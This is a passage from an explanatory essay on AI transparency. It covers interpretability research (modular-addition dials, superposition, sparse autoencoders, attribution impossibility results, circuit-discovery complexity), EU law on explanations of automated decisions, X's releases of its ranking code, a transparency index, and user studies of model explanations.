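3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c belongs at the same mark as a + b.

One dial is not enough in practice, because the wrong answer 45 belongs at mark 65, right next to the mark for the correct answer, 37, and scores 0.998. On the 35-mark dial, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores 1.4.

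### Why nobody could read this off the weights

The first table of weights holds 128 numbers for each input, with the waves mixed together. For example, adding the five cosine waves in equal parts gives 5.00, −1.97, −0.03, 1.08 and −2.34 for the inputs 0 to 4. Those numbers would be unlikely to make a reader think of a dial.

The pattern appeared when the researchers applied a Fourier transform, a standard procedure that splits a sequence of numbers into waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably strong in the table, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The information was in the weights all along, but someone had to suspect that it was periodic to know how to look for it. One member of the team, Tom Lieberum, noticed the periodicity, and Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm. The team says the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort".

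Most of the evidence came from testing the explanation against the network. A formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer. When the researchers replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Deleting everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

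These tests are much stronger than checking whether an explanation sounds right, but a good fit can still mislead. Networks can also do this task with a "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is close to the centre when the points are nearly opposite, so the network's confidence depends on the difference between the inputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the formula for the dial (or "clock") algorithm explains 81% of the variation in an artificial pizza network, so a good fit alone doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. A better test is whether its confidence depends on the difference between the inputs.

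The previous section imagined an adding network that might store its answers or carry digits. The real network started by memorising answers, but by the end of training it used neither method. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much it depended on the five frequencies during training. It memorised for about 1,400 passes, gradually built the dials until about pass 9,400, and only then lost the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed while it built the dials, so anyone who watched only its answers would have missed this.

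*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an extreme case in simpler networks that learn square waves for the same task. The researchers extracted the positions of the waves from networks that got 0.4% of answers right and used them to build idealised networks that got 95.8% right. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the particular frequencies a network settles on to its random starting weights.

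One could tell a lay user, roughly as the section on dials does, that the network turns several dials by both numbers and picks the answer on which the dials agree. This explanation is short and faithful enough to predict what the network will do, though it leaves out the 79 neurons that the formulas describe less well. Few users would need it, since they could check the sum with a calculator. A loan applicant needs an explanation more but is less likely to get one like this. The researchers could recognise the network's algorithm because mathematicians had understood rotations for centuries, whereas there is no comparable theory of who repays loans.

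### Small networks that remain unexplained

The addition network refutes Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is opaque only if a network with 227,000 weights counts as small. If it does, it was a small model that experts could not explain by inspecting it, at least until they had done a great deal of work. Søgaard could reply that the work was the inspection, but then "opaque" would mean little more than "not yet explained".

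*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, presents a harder case for the hypothesis. It offers a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights as tests for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. A patient person could read all 1,408 weights in under half an hour. Yet the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and ARC does not think the field is close to understanding the rest.

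ARC sets a demanding standard for full understanding, and one can often say something useful about a network without meeting that standard. Some of the networks are also recurrent, meaning they apply the same weights repeatedly. The hypothesis can therefore still hold if a long calculation counts as a large model, but its intuitive version, that a model is clear if it has few enough numbers to read, does not.

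### More features than neurons

In large language models, a neuron rarely seems to stand for just one thing, such as "missed a payment". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic.

One reason is distributed representation, in which a network spreads a single feature over many neurons. This need not be a serious obstacle. If two features lie along the diagonals of a chart whose axes are two neurons, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. The Fourier transform did something similar for the addition network.

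Superposition is harder to undo. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions (here, neurons). They trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

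Suppose that a bank's network did this with five facts about borrowers, each a direction in the plane of two activations:

| Feature | Angle | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Self-employed | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Student | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Retired | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Joint application | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first activation responds to all five features, so it has no sensible name. But the next layer can still distinguish the features if only one is present. For each feature, it multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. For a borrower who has missed a payment but has no other feature, this gives 1 for the missed payment, 0.31 for self-employment and for a joint application, and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and turning negative results into zero, with a "max"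 like the ones in the credit network, leaves only the missed payment.

When a self-employed person applies jointly with a partner, the two directions add up to (0.62, 0), which is exactly what a weaker version of "missed a payment" would produce. After the same subtraction, the next layer registers a missed payment and neither of the true facts. The network can still perform well if such mistakes are rare. Two or more features occur together in about 8% of cases if each is independently present 10% of the time, but in 81% if each is present half the time.

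The trade-off improves with more neurons, because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in their toy networks, but said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call superposition a hypothesis in large language models, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also list evidence that some features are not directions. The addition network is an example, since it represents a number as a position on a circle rather than as an amount along a single direction.

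### What sparse autoencoders find and miss

The usual tool for separating overlapping features is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list. Training minimises

error in the rebuilt activations + λ × amount of activity in the list

where λ sets how strongly the method prefers short descriptions. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that switch it on. Barez and colleagues report that such methods have recovered millions of features from large models, many of them much easier to interpret than single neurons, and that changing some of them changes the model's behaviour.

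The pentagon shows how the method can go wrong. For the joint applicant, it could list either self-employment and a joint application at full strength, or a missed payment at a strength of 0.62. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the method selects the second, which is false, because it is shorter. More data would not always help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

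Researchers can measure such failures by building artificial activations from known features. In one test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four designs rebuilt the activations well but found almost none of the true features, including one popular design that found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design found 99.9% of them. But when the researchers let the number of active features vary, as it probably does in real models, the fourth design found only 43% and the others 7% to 9%. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a problem for applicants with unusual circumstances, who most need someone to check how the network represented them.

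The features that the method does find may have misleading boundaries. As the list of features gets longer, the method tends to split a concept into ever narrower versions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this problem and the opposite one, in which a single feature combines things that often occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also discusses absorption, where a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a "taxi driver" feature might absorb some of "self-employed", so that the broader feature stays at zero for taxi drivers. An auditor who saw the zero could wrongly conclude that the network was ignoring self-employment.

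Different training runs can also give different answers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that on average 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. They traced this to a few enormous activations, which can put 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. Each run rebuilds that direction from a different set of features. The dominant direction also makes the usual measure of success nearly worthless, because a method could fail to explain a third of the remaining variation and still explain 99.96% of the total. A fairly simple fix is to set that direction aside, train on the remainder and add the direction back at the end. When Delisle and Tan did this in the affected models, the share of top features that matched between runs rose from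 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Even a stable, well-named feature might not be part of the model's own reasoning. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which editing a direction changed the model's answer through a route the model had not used before the edit. They also cite work in which features from networks with random weights got overall interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks in several of the settings tested. They conclude that recovering the true features, describing them well, identifying the real mechanism and being useful each need separate evidence. The evidence for usefulness is also mixed. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in, a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5 and a version based on sparse features scored 42.3, though the two used different layers.

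Some researchers try to avoid the problem by training networks with mostly zero weights or few active neurons, so that there is less to disentangle. Others settle for partial explanations that help with a particular safety task, which Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability. Researchers have made progress since the addition network, but they have mostly produced partial descriptions of large models. Nobody has an account of a large model that is nearly as complete as the five-dial account of that network.

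### A proof about attribution scores

An applicant might not care about features inside the network if a feature attribution could tell them, for example, whether a pay rise would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the most popular kinds of attribution cannot in general answer such questions.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, and their users often count these as advantages.

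The credit network already shows the difficulty. Suppose a borrower earns £60,000 and owes £110,000, and the baseline is zero income and zero debt. Income raises the score by 1.9 if it is added before debt, but lowers it by 1.8 if it is added after. The Shapley value for income is the average, +0.05, so the letter would list income as counting in the borrower's favour. But a pay rise of £5,000 would lower the score from −6.15 to −6.30.

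A cleverer reading of the number would not help, because models that behave differently can produce the same attribution. Suppose two lenders' models use only income, and both give a score of 0 at zero income and 0.3 at £30,000. The attribution must equal the difference between these two scores, so both lenders report +0.3 for income to an applicant who earns £30,000. At the first lender, the score rises steadily and reaches 0.35 at £35,000. At the second, it peaks at £25,000 and then falls, reaching 0.2 at £35,000. The two applicants get identical letters, but they would have to change their incomes in opposite directions to improve their scores.

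The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour of the model close to the applicant, one can adjust the model further from the applicant until the attribution has any chosen value. So whatever rule a user applies to the attribution, the guaranteed chance of being right when a pay rise helps plus the guaranteed chance of being right when it hurts cannot exceed 100%, a total that tossing a coin already achieves with 50% in each case.

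The theorem assumes that the input can vary over a range around the applicant and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which networks of moderate size can do, and that the user knows nothing about the model apart from the attribution.

The proof only requires that misleading networks exist, so the networks people actually train might not be misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. They checked whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods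 based on the slope near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no better than guessing on images. The datasets were small by current standards, but the results suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

Attributions are reliable if the model is linear, and the slope at the applicant's position is enough to answer a question about a tiny change. For larger changes, someone can run the model repeatedly with different inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to detect whether moving one input by up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. Under a formula derived by Bilodeau and colleagues, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of detecting such a change, so five trials detect it at least 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, reaching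 roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. A bank can easily run that many on its own network, but the applicant would need the bank to run them or provide access.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking inputs by importance. If income and rent rise and fall together, one network may rely on income while another, equally accurate, relies on rent. Any ranking that stays the same for both networks must then be wrong about one of them. The only way to be both faithful and consistent is to leave the two inputs unranked. A bank that retrains its network every month could therefore send the same applicant a letter with a different main reason each time, even though every letter was faithful to that month's network.

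### The cost of searching for circuits

Researchers who study the inside of a network often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce some behaviour on its own, because it would be easier to study than the whole network. But a layer of 512 neurons has about 10^154 subsets, too many to check one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether there is a faster way to find circuits.

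Many versions of the problem probably have no fast solution. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the problem remains hard for shallow networks. They rule out fast methods guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is within a fixed amount of the smallest possible, or within any chosen percentage of it, as well as several kinds of method that succeed only with high probability.

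Finding a circuit that works for *all* inputs is even harder than finding one that works for a single input. In the credit network, the neuron h1 is enough by itself for the applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000, since h2 is zero and the bank approves the loan either way. But for someone with the same income and a debt of £25,000, h1 alone gives a score of 0.2 and an approval, while the full network refuses the loan. Someone who tested the circuit only on the first applicant would think it a perfect explanation. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two tasks helps explain why published circuits often pass their discoverers' tests but fail on other inputs.

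These results cover the worst case for standard layered networks, which also form part of a transformer. A particular trained network might have a structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, but the addition network is one encouraging exception. The researchers found its five dials by guessing the right description and then testing it, not by trying subsets of neurons.

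A more modest goal, finding a working circuit with one neuron it cannot do without, is also feasible. One can delete neurons from the whole network one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but finding it takes at most one run of the network per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues observe that a well-known automatic method for finding circuits works in much this way, which would explain why it often gives interesting results without giving the smallest circuit. For single inputs, one can also translate some of the hard problems into logical formulas and pass them to existing solvers, which often work well in practice on problems that are intractable in theory. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

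Neither proof rules out a counterfactual explanation for a particular applicant, because a bank employee can change one number and rerun the network without using an attribution method or a circuit.

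## What disclosure has given users in law and practice

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recommended something close to that rerun to a credit agency that would not explain a score. The case began with a phone contract that cost €10 a month.

### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile operator refused a contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions made about them solely by automated means. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK that information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

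The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This was hard to reconcile with the refusal of her contract, because the information she received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit. The agency's account was easy to read, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in October 2019. The agency sent nothing more, Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

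The next court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to CK. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this, the agency would also have to list scores from the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In the credit example, this would be like publishing all nine numbers and a year of other applicants' results.

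The Court of Justice agreed that CK had a right to an explanation, since people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. But it held that neither merely sending "a complex mathematical formula" nor describing every step in detail would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, the agency must explain in plain language the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that, for a score like this one, a national court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

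By this standard, sending the applicant three lines of algebra would not meet our bank's duty, but telling them that £375 less debt would have changed the decision might well be enough. This is also the easiest part of the ruling to follow for a deep network, since the bank only has to rerun the network with a lower debt figure. But if "principles actually applied" means the algorithm that the network learned, the bank may have nothing to report. The Court did not discuss that problem. It may not have arisen, since the expert's list of factors and ranges reads more like a description of a points table than of a neural network.

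A few plain sentences are easier to read than the expert's list but harder to check. A specialist working for CK could have used the list to test whether the agency was telling the truth. Where a company claims a trade secret, the Court requires it to hand the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make its members aware of the ruling.

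The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, which leaves a large gap. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But an applicant whose loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence may have no claim under this provision.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has its own transparency rules, which apply to *providers*, who develop a system or put it on the market, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it in their work. If our bank had bought its network from a software company, that company would be the provider and the bank the deployer.

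Legislators changed the timetable at the last moment. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the general start date of 2 August 2026 stayed the same and that only certain duties moved. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

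| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Kind of duty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions covering accuracy and limits, and design the system so that deployers can interpret its output | Disclosure, with some explanation | No |
| Article 50(1) | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Disclosure | Yes |
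| Article 50(2) | Providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text | Disclosure | Yes |
| Article 50(3) and (4) | Deployers must tell people about emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | Disclosure | Yes |
| Article 86 | Deployers must give a person harmed by a decision a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation | Disputable |

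Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services (including credit scoring), and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The marking duty in Article 50(2) has applied to new systems since August 2026. For systems already on the market, it began on 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this deferral does not extend to the other transparency duties, such as those on chatbots and deepfakes.

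The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, which suggests that it has applied since August. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems do not apply for another year, so a bank that received a request for an explanation today could argue that the article does not apply yet.

Nearly everything now clearly in force is therefore a duty to disclose. Article 50 requires telling people that a machine is involved, which can be useful to know, but not why it produced its output. Article 13 comes closer, since it uses "transparent" to mean that the output can be interpreted, but by the bank rather than the applicant. Only Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation. That right is wider than CK's in one respect, because it includes decisions in which a human has the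 final say, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For now, an applicant in the EU who wants reasons will usually do better with the GDPR.

### X publishes its code

On 31 March 2023 Twitter (now X) published much of the code that picks posts for its "For You" feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders could work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) set out to test that claim in *A Code-Level Audit of X*.

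The 2023 system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts and used trained models to estimate how likely the user was to like each one, reply to it and so on. It multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, added up the results and ranked the posts by the total. The company chooses these weights, unlike the weights inside a network. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, thought this formula was the most important part of the release. The company adjusts the weights often and stores them outside the code, so it had to publish them separately.

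A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, with weights of 13.5 and 0.5. Consider two posts, ignoring every other kind of engagement:

- Post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235.
- Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.295.

Post B ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like post A. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) reports that in August 2026 X published a reply weight of only 5.0 for its newer system. If the weight for a like were still 0.5, post A would score 0.15 and post B 0.125, and the order would reverse. With the published weights, users can work out by simple arithmetic what the company chose to reward and how that choice changed.

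The percentages in the example are invented, though, and a user in 2023 could not have replaced them with real ones. Twitter released neither the trained models nor the data behind them, and Narayanan thinks releasing them would have violated users' privacy. It also left out the classifier code for detecting most kinds of rule-breaking, even though platforms increasingly demote rule-breaking posts quietly instead of removing them. He concluded that nobody could use the release to find out why a particular post had or had not reached a particular person.

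Users learned some general things from Twitter's code. People had more or less known that paying subscribers got a boost, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, but the code showed that the boost doubled a post's score for people who did not follow the author and quadrupled it for those who did. Narayanan warns that doubling a score need not double the number of readers. He also noticed, in one line of a table, a heavy weight on negative feedback. This was a real benefit to users, who could improve their feeds by spending some time marking posts as uninteresting.

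### Where the trail stops

In September 2025 X published a large update, and Bekavac and Mayer audited the repository, which had about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced what each decision depended on. In 13 places, the trace led to something missing from the release. The missing parts included the ranking model and the layer in which Grok, X's language model, can label posts as spam or low quality, with no published definition of either. The 30 ranking weights were in the code, but every one was set to 0.0, with the real values stored elsewhere, so the formula as published would give every post a score of zero.

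When X's system considers showing a paying subscriber's reply to someone who does not follow them, an outsider can establish that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. The default settings multiply its score by 0.75 because the reader does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, leaving 56% of the original, but X can override both numbers. The model also receives the author's subscription status. Outsiders cannot tell whether this helps or hurts the reply, because the explicit boosts of 2023 no longer run.

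Some of the code can mislead auditors because the current feed never uses it. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to missing settings in these old files. They say that if they hadn't checked whether the code was still in use, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

Bekavac and Mayer's most interesting finding is that the Grok layer, when on, labels each post's political leaning, which users had no reason to suspect. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and they found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the system can also record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served to each viewer. This logging is off by default, and outsiders cannot see whether X turned it on or what X does with the records.

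X released a rewritten system in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most of the rules of thumb, and that a transformer based on Grok predicted what each user would engage with. X withheld the engagement weights this time, citing security. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, complained that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. John Thickstun of Cornell University complained in the same article that decisions were moving into networks that even the company's engineers do not understand.

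X could solve the problem of secrecy that Lazzaroni raises by publishing a file, but the opacity that Thickstun raises gets worse as the network replaces written rules. An expert comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk doesn't need anyone to program a political slant into the feed, because it is enough if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. If this conjecture about X is true, nobody would find the slant by reading the code.

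X has since disclosed more. In May, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide to the new code, announced that outsiders could run the pipeline from end to end. The August release added the ranking weights and many of the filters, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It also came with a tool that lets people who post regularly download a file showing any labels X has applied to their account or posts in the past month. Social Media Today reported that X was then testing the tool on a random group of accounts at least a year old.

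For an ordinary user, the label file is probably more useful than all the code, because it is about them. Someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts could check it for a label to complain about. The rest is harder to understand. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, suggested that people give the source code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects their visibility. They would get a readable answer, but would have little way to check whether it was faithful to how the system works.

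Until someone checks, they would also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to verify this.

### Models that anyone can download

X left the ranking model out of its 2023 and 2025 releases, so it is hard to tell how much of outsiders' ignorance was due to secrecy and how much to opacity. The two are easier to separate in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. One such model is Grok-1, a language model with 314 billion weights that xAI released in 2024. X's ranking network uses code adapted from it.

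Suppose a letting agency uses an open-weight model to rank rental applications, and the model puts one near the bottom. A tenants' adviser could download the same model and resubmit the application with a different surname or a higher income to see whether its ranking changes. The adviser could do this thousands of times without anyone's permission, on a copy that the developer cannot change or withdraw. If the model were available only through a company's website, the company could limit the number of attempts or replace the model before the adviser finished.

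This works only if the adviser knows which model the agency used and what instructions it gave the model. The agency keeps both secret, and the developer's openness doesn't reveal them. Many developers who publish weights don't publish the training data, so "open" often describes only one part of the system.

Even with the instructions, the adviser would learn which changes move the application up the list, but not what the network computes to produce the ranking. Researchers can examine a network's internal computations, but Grok-1 has over a million times as many weights as the network that adds on five dials. Now that xAI has published the weights, anyone can study what Grok-1 computes, but the question remains unanswered.

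### Scoring companies on what they publish

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) is the best-known attempt to measure disclosure by AI developers. It breaks transparency down into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and scores each company by the number of yes answers. The indicators cover what went into a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself (such as its capabilities and risks), and what happens after release, such as how the company distributes the model and which uses it forbids.

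*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The fall is not due only to changes in companies' behaviour, because the set of companies and the indicators also changed. Companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and AI21 Labs, consistently scored higher than those that sell to consumers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which the paper attributes to a shared wish not to score badly and little incentive to stand out. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into taking part.

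The index measures only disclosure. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer discloses the size of its model, and any size earns the point. A company could score 100 while its users had no idea why the model had answered them as it did. The index is still useful to a hospital choosing between suppliers, or to a legislator who wants to know whether voluntary disclosure is working, and the drop since 2024 suggests that it isn't working very well.

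### Seeing and knowing

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is the most quoted critique of transparency as a remedy. They argue that people who call for transparency tend to assume that seeing inside a system is enough to understand it and hold it to account, and they list ten reasons why it may not be. Disclosure can hide important information among irrelevant details. It can leave interpretation to individuals who lack the time or skill for it. It can quickly become outdated as systems change, and it achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what they see. They recommend looking across a system to the people and institutions around it, as well as inside it.

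X's code releases illustrate most of this. They include old code that no longer runs, which makes the important parts harder to find. In 2023 Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received two substantial updates in two and a half years. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) audits Twitter's system for suggesting accounts to follow and makes a point similar to Ananny and Crawford's. The published code helps to show which factors count, but not how the algorithm and its users shape each other over time.

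Effects like those aren't visible in a ranking formula, so researchers usually have to observe people to study them. In a *Nature* experiment summarised by Nature Asia (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They found that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts, demoted traditional news outlets, and could shift political attitudes. Moving people back to the chronological feed had little effect on their views.

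The case for disclosure is stronger if ordinary users aren't expected to read what is disclosed. Hardly anyone will trace 615,000 lines of code, but two researchers did, and they could compare versions to date when the subscriber boosts disappeared. The European consumer organisation BEUC has argued that posts with a paid boost should carry an advertising label, which is much easier to argue when the boost is on record. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* reconstructs the 2023 ranking system from the published design and tests the new weights in that reconstruction. Researchers can also turn each of the 13 gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found into a specific request under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, which gives approved researchers a right to some non-public data.

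Ananny and Crawford's objections apply most strongly to disclosure that a company controls. X chose what to publish and when, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to data. The GDPR lets the authorities make those choices instead, which seems better for users, though slow. CK won her case against the credit agency in October 2019, but when the Court of Justice sent the matter back to Vienna in February 2025, a judge there still had to decide what the agency must tell her.

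## Experiments on explanations handed to users

If the credit agency in Vienna explains its score to CK, she will probably get a fixed text that she cannot question. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on user studies and notes that static explanations are still the most common.

Researchers have tested whether explanations help the users who receive them, but they have measured different kinds of help. They measure understanding by asking people to predict what a model will do, and trust by asking whether they would rely on it. They measure decisions by checking whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation can improve one of these and make another worse.

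### A formula for apartment prices

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining opaque models afterwards tends to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm, and that courts and hospitals should instead use models people can read. A bank, for example, might replace its neural network with a short points table.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a simple linear formula.

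The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Within each group, about half could see the formula and the rest saw only the model's predictions. Another group had no model. The two models made the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

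The two-input formula was easy to learn, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see it guessed the model's predictions more accurately than anyone else, so it improved their understanding. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-input version, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments. People would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its figures.

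The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom and ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it therefore added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and gave a price that was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula, including the amount per bathroom, corrected this price less than people who could not. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but the sample also included a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the formula estimated its price less accurately than people who could not, and people with no model at all were the most accurate.

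A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then looked for the cause. One possibility was that people who had just guessed the model's inflated price correctly found it hard to move away from that number. Another was that the formula showed them so many figures that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

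In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. The harm came back, which suggests that guessing was not the main cause. But it essentially disappeared for people who saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A bank could easily show its loan officers a similar warning, although someone would first have to work out which applicants count as unusual.

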